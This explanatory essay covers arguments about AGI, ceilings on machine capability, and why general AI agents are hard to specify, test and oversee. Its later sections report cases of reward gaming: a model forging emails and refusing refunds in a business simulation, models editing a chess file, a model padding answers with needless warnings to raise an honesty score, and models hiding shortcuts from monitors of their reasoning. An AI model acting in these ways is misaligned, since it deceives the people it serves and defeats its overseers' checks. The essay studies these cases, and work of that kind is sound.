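Two older arguments are still popular. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows that minds differ from machines. A machine that proves theorems follows such a set of rules, so there is a true statement that it can't prove, but Lucas claimed that a human who studies the rules can see that it is true. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument further and proposed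 that the brain relies on physical processes that no Turing machine can compute. If he is right, the second premise of the physicalist case is false.

The argument's weak point is its claim that the human can know the statement is true. Both the human and the machine can prove that it is true if the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. To do better than the machine, the human has to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know this about rules as complicated as those of a whole mind. People aren't reliably consistent, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as they do. Lucas also has the same sort of limit as the machine, because "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so without contradiction. As for the new physics, nobody has found an uncomputable process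 in the brain.

In 1980, John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand.

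The argument about control doesn't depend on who is right, because Searle assumes that the room performs perfectly. If someone asked the room for a way into a bank's computers and used the answer, the bank would lose the same amount of money whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese. Searle also accepted that physical things can think, and Rapaport notes that he called our bodies and brains machines.

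### Contaminated tests and new theorems

If no theorem rules AGI out, the evidence has to come from what AI systems do. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the usual evidence, rising scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), is much weaker than it appears. A main reason is *contamination*. Models train on text from the web, which often includes the questions and answers of public tests. In one experiment they cite, testers removed a wrong option from multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing option. That is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all its forms.

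Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Another team released a harder version in 2025, with some problems taken from private code, and leading models scored about 23% on it.

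Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse. The 59.4% comes from problems that a model had trouble with, so it can't be taken as the rate for the whole benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith say that part of the fall to 23% reflects longer and harder tasks. They also say that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence without disproving it, because a bad test doesn't show that an ability is missing.

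Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that machines won't be able to cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Newly proved theorems are much better evidence on this point than any benchmark, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. They dated their essay October 9, 2026. Six weeks later, as Understanding AI reported, Alpöge announced the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from work with Claude.

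AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence against their main thesis. They call mathematics a "logic system", with explicit rules that stay the same from one day to the next, and they never denied that computers are good at such systems. A model can also practise mathematics millions of times with a program to check its answers. Negotiating a contract and calming a frightened patient don't have fixed, explicit rules, and a model can't practise them in this way.

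Landgrebe and Smith describe the kind of test that would bear on their thesis, and they expect machines to fail it. Testers would keep supplying new data from changing, real-world conditions, and developers couldn't see the data in advance. A proof can't replace such a test. An AI agent that ran a hospital's purchasing through several years of strikes, shortages and new regulations would come close to passing it.

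## Is there a ceiling on machine capability near the human level?

Even if a computer can do everything a brain does, it might not be able to do much more. Someone who says that nothing limits machine capability could mean three different things:

- There is no limit at all. This is false, because physics and logic limit every machine.
- There is no limit near the human level. The argument about control relies on this claim.
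- No practical obstacle will stop progress soon. This depends on data, energy, money and how hard research becomes.

Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another. Progress can stop far short of a physical limit for ordinary reasons, such as the price of fuel. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, although the physical limit, the speed of light, is about a million times their speed.

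### Why the brain is an unlikely maximum

The human brain evolved under tight constraints. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The adult brain runs on about 20 watts, which have to come from food. Its fastest signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second. Evolution also couldn't start again with a better design, because every change had to work in a living animal. Engineers have none of these constraints. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

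In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks what evidence there is that human intelligence isn't the limit. One answer is that people's abilities differ so much. The best mathematicians solve problems that most people can't follow, though their brains are about the same size and use about as much power. It would be a strange coincidence if those few people had reached the maximum for machines of any size.

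Energy use also suggests that there is no ceiling near the human level. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that this limit allows ordinary computers about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, while the chips of early 2025 managed about 10¹³. The note puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations. Over 30 years at 20 watts, that is about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, five times the efficiency of the chips but 600,000 times below the limit. Nobody really knows how to count a brain's operations, but even if this figure were a thousand times too low, there would still be room for a 600-fold improvement over the brain.

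### Six advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that computers have over brains:

- **Input and output speed.** A language model can take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal speed.** Faster chips speed up each line of thought, and more chips allow more lines of thought at once.
- **Memory.** Models already memorise large parts of the web, and a computer's working memory can be far larger than a person's.
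- **Independence from hardware.** The same program can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- **Exact copying.** A copy has everything the original has learned, and its operators can pause it, store it and start it again.
- **Sharing of experience.** Copies can exchange full records of what happened to them, or even the parameter adjustments they learned from it.

The ability to copy AI systems may matter most in practice. A company that has one good AI system can run 10,000 copies of it as soon as it has enough computers, whereas a new surgeon takes more than a decade to train, and their skill is lost when they retire.

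All six advantages grow with more compute, so the gap between machines and people widens as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems as well as single ones. They also mention possible disadvantages for machines. Digital computing may always use more energy than the brain's analogue computing. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argues that people form deep, compact ideas about the world because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can send and receive almost everything may never need such ideas, and so never form them.

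### How fast could a machine think?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction, estimate the possible speed advantage in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The calculation is short:

1. Even a fast neuron fires only about 100 times a second.
2. A transistor can switch billions of times a second. Take one billion.
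3. Suppose that doing the work of one firing takes 1,000 switches, one after another. The circuit then does the work of a million firings a second.
4. A million is 10,000 times 100, so the circuit is 10,000 times as fast as the neuron.

At that speed, a machine would get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this speed to show what existing hardware would allow if somebody knew the right computation to run on it, not to predict how fast AI will run. Their 1,000 steps cover the signal a neuron sends, but not what determines whether it fires. Scientists disagree about how much computation that takes, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 sequential steps. Real AI systems also lose a lot of time moving data between memory and processors.

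*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates thinking faster from thinking better in AI research. Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of compute, and capability is the share of research tasks that it can do at all. Models that ignore this difference imply, implausibly, that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

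Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. Who is right probably depends on the kind of work. The agents that turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form could divide up a proof that people already knew, and a program could check each piece. Nobody could have divided up the invention of general relativity this way, because nobody knew what the pieces were.

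### The theoretical top of the scale

To say how capable machines could become, we need a measure of general intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of Genewein's co-authors, proposed one in 2007. Their score is an agent's average success over every task that a computer program could define. Simpler tasks, meaning those a shorter program can define, count for more. Each extra bit in the program halves the task's weight, so a 10-bit task counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

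Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. AIXI treats every possible program as a theory of the world and gives more weight to shorter programs. It discards programs that don't fit what it has seen, then picks the action with the highest long-run reward, averaged over the remaining programs. Suppose AIXI has pressed a button four times and received a coin on the first and third presses. "A coin on every other press" is a shorter program than "a coin on presses one and three, then never again", so AIXI considers a coin on the fifth press more likely than not. It also experiments when what it learns seems likely to increase its later reward.

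Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate what it would do. It would have to account for every program, including those that run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones do. Hutter and others have designed programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, but the compute that the simple versions need grows too fast to be practical.

AIXI shows that this scale has a top, and nothing in the mathematics makes the human level special. AIXI can also handle worlds whose rules keep changing, as long as some program describes the changes, so Landgrebe and Smith's objection about non-ergodic processes doesn't apply to it. But it doesn't show how close a machine of realistic size could get to the top. The score also averages over all possible worlds, and we care about success in only one of them.

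### Limits that no machine escapes

A superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. The table gives the kinds of limit that Genewein and colleagues discuss, with examples.

| Source of the limit | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light; computing without heat by ordinary means | Chips about 3 million times as efficient as those of 2025 |
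| The pace of events | Learning the five-year effects of a drug in an afternoon, unless a simulation is good enough | Choosing better drugs to test |
| Making things | Building a factory instantly or without materials | Designing a factory that is quicker to build |
| Measurement | Exact weather forecasts for months ahead | Better forecasts for next week |
| Complexity | Provably perfect chess, which needs an impossibly large search | Chess far better than any person's |
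| Logic | A program that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop | Correct answers for very many programs |

These limits all apply to people too. They are a poor guide to what a machine will be able to do, because a good approximation is often enough, as it is when planning delivery routes. For example, we can't infer from any of them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

Thinking faster is less useful than it may seem, because events still take time. A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person could do 10,000 years' worth of human thinking while it waited for a one-year experiment to finish. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no amount of reading and reflection will reveal how cells age, because the experiments haven't been done. This is a good argument against sudden cures, but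 it applies much less to AI in mathematics or software, where most experiments take place inside a computer.

### Is intelligence a single scale?

Kelly's main objection is that "smarter than humans" doesn't mean anything, because minds combine many abilities, each with its own scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a calculator is far better than we are at arithmetic, but neither ranks above or below us overall. Kelly expects machines to exceed us at many abilities, but doesn't expect any one machine to exceed us at all of them, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another.

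He is right about the ladder, and people who take general intelligence seriously can agree with him. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any single-number measure of this ability will be arbitrary. The Legg-Hutter score has this problem, since changing the weights on the tasks would change how some systems rank.

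We can sometimes compare capability without reducing it to a single number. If a machine does better than a person at all of ten skills, it is more capable at those skills however we weight them. If it does better at only eight, the answer depends on which eight. A system that is better than its overseers at finding security flaws and concealing its actions is a problem for them even if it is worse at unrelated skills.

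Trade-offs may make a general machine worse than specialised machines at their own tasks, but the relevant comparison is with people. A phone takes worse pictures than a good camera and calculates more slowly than a supercomputer, but it is better than its owner at navigating, calculating and remembering phone numbers.

Kelly also looked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially on any measure and found none, but some now exists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, in which the length of the software and research tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled every four to seven months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that whether progress is "exponential" often depends on the choice of measure. If a chess program's rating rises by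 100 points every year, its progress looks linear, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent are multiplied by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. METR's measure could also become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on this kind of task, even though the model might still lack abilities that the tasks don't test.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Some tasks do have a ceiling at the human level. A careful adult plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so even the best machine can only draw. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that many important tasks are more like this than like chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially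 if the human forecasters work in teams with simple software.

Their reason is *irreducible error*, the part of any error that comes from chance. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning. A common penalty for a forecast is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). A forecaster who says 60% gets an average penalty of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, still gets 0.21. If trained people are already this close to perfect, no machine can beat them by much.

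The argument's weak point is that the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read every local newspaper and poll might have good reason to say 95%, and would then have an average penalty of under 0.05. Machines can read far more than people, so they may have less irreducible error. Only a record of real forecasts can show whether the extra reading helps with elections.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats both predictions as already false or soon to be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) offers some support, citing work in which AI systems were, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. This is a kind of forecasting at which people had no obvious lack of skill. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitical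 forecasting, so this work doesn't refute it.

Their prediction about persuasion is even harder to check. They point out that tests of AI persuasion involve only small acts, such as saying whether one believes a claim or giving up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. No ethical experiment can test whether a machine could persuade someone to ruin themselves. They also admit that both predictions need to be more precise, for example about how much to allow for a human persuader's limited patience. Even if there were a ceiling on skill, it would not cap a machine's influence, because a machine only as persuasive as a good salesman could still talk to a million people at the same time.

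These examples reflect a broader claim that AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess is an exception, since a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They think there are few such tasks because speed rarely matters much outside games. If there turn out to be many, the person will contribute nothing to the team in those tasks, so it wouldn't be reassuring that the team is as good as the machine. In a later guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving itself. A bank's rule that a person must approve large payments is one such limit, but it limits what the system may do, not how capable it is.

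### Could human concepts be the ceiling?

A plateau near the human level would be less of a coincidence if it resulted from training on human writing. Language models learn mostly from such writing, and so from human concepts. Alexander Lerchner, another of Genewein's co-authors, suspects that this creates an *abstraction barrier*, which would let models recombine our ideas but not form fundamentally new ones. If a current model were trained on just as much text, all of it written with the knowledge available before Isaac Newton, it seems very unlikely that it would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack even calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

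Games provide some evidence against the barrier. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, but people supplied the rules and the definition of winning. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field and creating a new way of thinking. They put AI's achievements so far, including new theorems, mostly in the first two groups. If an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis and mathematicians find a new way of thinking in the proof, that will count strongly against the barrier.

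The barrier is the best reason I know of to expect a plateau at roughly our level, but it would be a leaky one.

Thousands of fast, tireless copies of a human-level system could still achieve more together than any one person, at least on work they can divide. New concepts have to be tested against the world, so a system that formed them would still have to wait for experiments.

### Practical brakes

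Progress could also stop for ordinary reasons, at any level.

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning already gets around this limit in mathematics and programming, but checking an answer in biology takes slow, expensive laboratory work.

Larger AI systems need more chips, power stations and investment. Whether that investment continues depends on what AI earns, which is hard to predict.

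Research gets harder over time because the easy discoveries come first. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training 18 times as many people takes decades. If AI systems could do the research, a company could run 18 times as many of them after little more than a year of growth in effective compute at the current rate. The systems would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

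**Deliberate slowdown.** Governments or companies might hold back development after an accident or a public backlash, although competition pushes the other way.

Even if AI stopped becoming more capable, the tasks that are most expensive for it today would become affordable to almost anyone. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI task by three quarters each year. At that rate, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten.

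### Where would self-improvement level off?

I. J. Good's idea that machines could design better machines now has a mathematical literature, much of which focuses on a number called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of the total effort then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. If r is 1.5, for example, one doubling makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers for the next doubling. If r is 0.7, they can run only 1.6 times as many.

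Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the data are limited. A need for ever more compute to test ideas for ever larger models could hold back progress, but the evidence on this is mixed.

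In the simplest models with r above 1, capability reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord shows that this depends on ignoring the *generation time*, the time it takes for one improvement to help produce the next. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers let them do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month, because making the chips takes time. The first five doublings take just under four years, and after that there is one a month. Speed still grows by a factor of about 4,000 a year, but it never reaches infinity. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so generation times are still far from zero.

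Ord finds it plausible that growth would first speed up as AI took over the research, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and then flatten out. It might flatten out at the limits of intelligence itself, or much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data or the AI system that started the process.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how a burst of self-improvement could end. The key quantity is

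R = gain / hardening.

The gain is how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research, counting only the part that makes it into the next system. The hardening is how quickly further improvements become more difficult. While R, the gain divided by the hardening, is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. In Burtsev's examples, progress within a research approach, such as today's neural networks, runs from 0 to 1, and the hardening at point x is 2/(1 − x). If the gain were always 5, R would be 2.5 at the start, 1.25 halfway and 0.5 at x = 0.8. After x = 0.6, R would be below 1, and progress would continue but improvements would no longer lead to larger ones. With a gain of 12, that point would be at 0.83. For illustration, Burtsev puts AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, so R would fall below 1 between the two with a gain of 5, and just past superintelligence with a gain of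 12. Nobody has measured the real gain, and a new research approach could start the process again.

Forethought estimates that effective compute has room to grow by a factor of about 10¹² through better software, 10⁶ through better chips, and 10⁵ through more chips powered by energy collected on Earth. The software figure is the least certain, because it is the midpoint of a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ and relies on a comparison with how efficiently people learn.

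These factors are so large that compute alone is unlikely to impose a ceiling near the human level, but effective compute is not the same as capability. If each tenfold increase removes a third of a language model's loss above the floor, twelve increases leave less than 1% of it, and there is then almost nothing more to gain from predicting text. Further progress would have to come from practice on problems with checkable answers, and Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make current systems excel at tasks where their work can't be checked. Genewein and colleagues call the shortage of good checks the *evaluation problem*, and it gets worse above the human level because people can no longer supply the correct answers. Machines may therefore pass us by a wide margin in subjects where a program can check the work, but stay much closer to us where only people can judge it.

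## Why is a general system harder to specify, test and check than a narrow one?

A shortage of good checks slows the training of AI systems and also makes the finished systems hard to supervise. This would be true even if they had no aims of their own and never resisted anyone (concerns covered in the next section). A chess program receives a position and returns a legal move, whereas a general agent at a garden furniture firm might read email, bargain with suppliers, pay invoices, answer customers and write reports for the managers.

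### Saying what the system should do

The rules of chess define a win exactly. A player wins when the opponent's king is under attack and no legal move can save it. A short piece of code can recognise this, so engineers can train the program directly on the goal they want it to achieve.

Nobody can write code that directly measures how well an AI agent has carried out the instruction "help this company". Helping could mean raising this year's profit, keeping customers for the next five years, or advising the owner to sell. The owner would recognise many bad outcomes but couldn't list them all beforehand. Training needs a numerical score, so developers use a stand-in for helping, such as the bank balance, customers' star ratings, or the scores another model gives the agent's reports.

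A measure that stands in for the real goal may track it closely until somebody starts to maximise the measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in the economy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Split the score of any plan into two parts,

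M = V + G,

where M is the measured score, V is what the plan is really worth to the firm, and G is whatever changes the score without helping. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest M. V and G vary independently from plan to plan, each in a bell curve around zero, and the standard deviation of V is 1. The average result depends on how widely G varies.

| Standard deviation of G | Score of the chosen plan | Its real value |
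|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

Chess belongs in the top row because in chess the score is the goal. In the bottom row the score is more than three times as high, but the firm gets less than a third of the benefit, so a manager who saw only the score would wrongly think the system was doing better.

G tends to vary more widely when a system can do more things. An agent that can only set prices has few ways to raise the bank balance except by selling furniture, but one that also has an email account and some control over invoices has many more. The same measure can therefore work well for a weak or narrow system and badly for a strong, general one.

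Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, gives models a simulated vending-machine business to run and ranks them by their final virtual bank balance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), the model forged confirmation emails, took advantage of mistakes in invoices, gave suppliers false information and refused refunds for faulty goods. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that it should ignore a customer's refund request because a refund would lower its balance and therefore its final score.

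This is *reward gaming*, which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. The owner of a real shop would not want forged emails, even to raise the bank balance, though in this test the customers didn't exist and models were in fact ranked by their bank balance.

Even chess becomes hard to specify when the player is a general system. In a 2025 experiment at Palisade Research, language models with access to a computer had to beat a strong chess program, and some altered the file that held the position. The definition of a win is the same for a chess program, but it can't cheat this way because it can only produce moves.

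Developers can add a rule against each trick they discover, but the rule is another stand-in for what they want. In February 2026, Anthropic was training its model Mythos Preview with a reward designed to encourage honesty. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), the model learned to pile up warnings and qualifications because they raised its score. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the task.

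By that spring, the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. Its review found problems in more than 10% of the training environments, and showed that human reviewers had dismissed some genuine alerts as false alarms. By contrast, the makers of a chess program have to get only one set of rules right, and chess players checked those rules long ago.

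### What a perfect test record proves

Suppose the makers of the office agent try it on 10,000 tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The usual standard of 95% confidence rules out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the tests leave open:

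(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000.

The last column of the table assumes a billion uses, which a popular AI system can reach quickly.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 10,000 tests | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |

A perfect record is thus compatible with up to 300,000 failures. The real number could be far lower, even zero, but these tests can't establish that. In general, n tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 3/n. To lower that limit to one failure in a billion uses, the testers would need 3 billion tests without a failure, three times the number of uses.

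How much this matters depends on the failure. Misspelling a customer's name 300,000 times would be a nuisance, but sending 300,000 payments to the wrong account would be a disaster. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan similarly argues that agents get so many chances to cheat in a day's work that even a low rate of cheating adds up to frequent dishonesty.

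A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine each result automatically. But a person has to check the work of an AI agent that does office tasks. At ten minutes a task, checking 10,000 tasks takes nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year for one person.

The tests also have to be independent. If they consist of 100 tasks, each worded 100 ways, and the agent treats every wording of a task alike, they count as only 100 tests. The limit then rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

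Above all, the calculation holds only if real use resembles the tests. Suppose one use in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the agent fails at 5% of these. A billion uses would include about a million such cases, and the agent would fail at about 50,000 of them. It could still pass every test, and running ten times as many tests of the familiar kinds would not reveal these failures.

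Narrow systems have this problem too. KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person, trained on millions of games against itself. Researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an opponent that beat it in over 97% of games, using strange tactics that even human amateurs could beat. KataGo's training had hardly prepared it for such play. But Go has a fixed board and fixed rules, so the researchers knew where to search for a weakness and could tell at once when they had found one.

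A small change in the setting can change how a general system behaves. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst of the company's flawed tasks. This model cheated on other tasks that it would be graded on. It refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, as the normal version did, but the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

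Testers who tried only ordinary conversations would have found nothing wrong with this model. To catch the problem, testers had to think of combining a harmful request with the signs of an exam, and a general system allows an enormous number of such combinations. Testing is even harder when a model can detect that it is being tested, as a later section explains.

Good test scores may also reflect preparation for the tests. Some Google employees saw problems when Gemini 4 Argon built websites and apps, and doubted that it was as good at real programming as its scores suggested, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Google called such claims inaccurate, and the doubts of a few anonymous employees are weak evidence. But it is reasonable to suspect such preparation whenever a company competes on published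 scores, because by Goodhart's law a test becomes a less reliable measure once it is a target.

A general system's good results in one job may be little evidence that it will do another well. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of AI in policing, point out that evidence about narrow systems accumulates. If several police forces use software to compare faces, it does the same task everywhere, so one force can learn from another's results. A general model might summarise witness statements for one force and sort emergency calls for another. Each use needs its own evidence, and a new version of the model can make the old evidence out of date.

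### Looking inside

When tests can't cover every case, engineers can sometimes find faults by reading the program. In an older chess program, a programmer wrote the line that values a queen at nine pawns, and other engineers can read it and decide whether they agree. The best chess programs now contain neural networks, whose parameters come from training and don't have such clear meanings. This is acceptable in chess because a move is easy to check against the rules and the worst result is a lost game.

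With a narrow tool, developers can get around this problem by changing one input at a time and watching the output. Relins and Birks describe this method for a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Developers can change the offender's age from 24 to 34 and see how far the estimate moves. If it jumps when they change only the postcode, they have reason to worry. This works because the program has few inputs and produces one number. A general model might read 60 pages of email and write three pages in reply, so developers have no short list of inputs to vary and no single number to compare.

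*Interpretability* research tries to work out what happens inside a network. Researchers can now trace how a model reached some answers, as Lindsey and colleagues did for a question about the capital of Texas. Developers also train small programs called probes to recognise a known pattern in a model's activity, such as one that accompanies a dangerous request. But tracing fails more often than it succeeds, and nobody can yet inspect a large model and certify that it contains no harmful behaviour. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't look inside it at all.

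Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is much easier to read. Google discovered by accident that training can easily spoil it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

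Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common during the run. If those signs are a fair guide, for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were about 1,260 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 112 to about 459, yet an overseer who counted suspicious words would have reported an improvement.

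This probably happens because a model can reduce the penalty either by giving up the shortcut, which loses the reward the shortcut earns, or by leaving out the sentence about it, which loses nothing. Training strengthens whatever scores better, so the model need not intend to deceive. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports this explanation. Both the accident and the comparison come from small-scale training, and the accidental run was not part of any model that Google released.

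Written reasoning can also become misleading even when nobody penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on freely available models and training tasks. In some runs, the researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour. The models still learned to exploit flaws in the tasks, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the original model's style while the reward changed what the models did.

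Written reasoning is still useful. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's report, notes that Google counts monitoring this reasoning among its most effective techniques and avoids training on the monitors' output to keep the monitoring useful. The commentary adds that Argon can often evade the monitoring when it has a reason to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. The reasoning is therefore probably most trustworthy on problems the model can't solve without writing down its steps, and may have little to do with the answer on easy ones.

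### Judging work that one could not do

A spectator who would lose to the chess program in 20 moves can still see who has won. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to produce. Mathematicians write a theorem and every step of its proof in a language with exact rules, and a fairly simple program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, has 17 million lines, according to Understanding AI. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 years of full-time work to read it, but a proof checker can verify it without anyone reading every line.

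The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means. This is the specification problem again on a much smaller scale, since experts can go over the statement and its definitions by hand.

Suppose the office agent writes a 40-page report that advises the furniture firm to move its warehouse to another town. The managers can look up the rents in the report. They are much less likely to notice that it never mentions flooding, because it contains no false statement about flooding for them to catch. If they follow the advice, they will find out in a few years how well the new warehouse works, but they will never know how the old one would have done.

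Relins and Birks argue that to find the errors in an analysis, a reviewer must either know the right analysis already or work it out independently. In the first case the reviewer didn't need the machine, and in the second the reviewer does the work the machine was supposed to save. They conclude that an organisation can't have both the full saving and meaningful human oversight.

This is too strong as a general rule, because checking often takes less time than doing. Following up a reference, for example, is usually quicker than finding it. Reviewers can also check a sample. If an agent writes 10,000 summaries and 2% of them contain a serious error, a reviewer who examines a random 500 will see about 10 bad ones and can estimate the error rate quite well. The other 190 or so will still go into use, so sampling measures quality without making each summary safe. It also works only if the reviewer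 can recognise a bad summary, so the dilemma remains for work beyond the reviewer's own skill.

Computer code is easier to check than a report, because programs can test it automatically, but harder to check than a proof. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by David Rein in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. For example, code can give the right results but be too tangled for anyone to maintain, and a test of the results won't reveal that.

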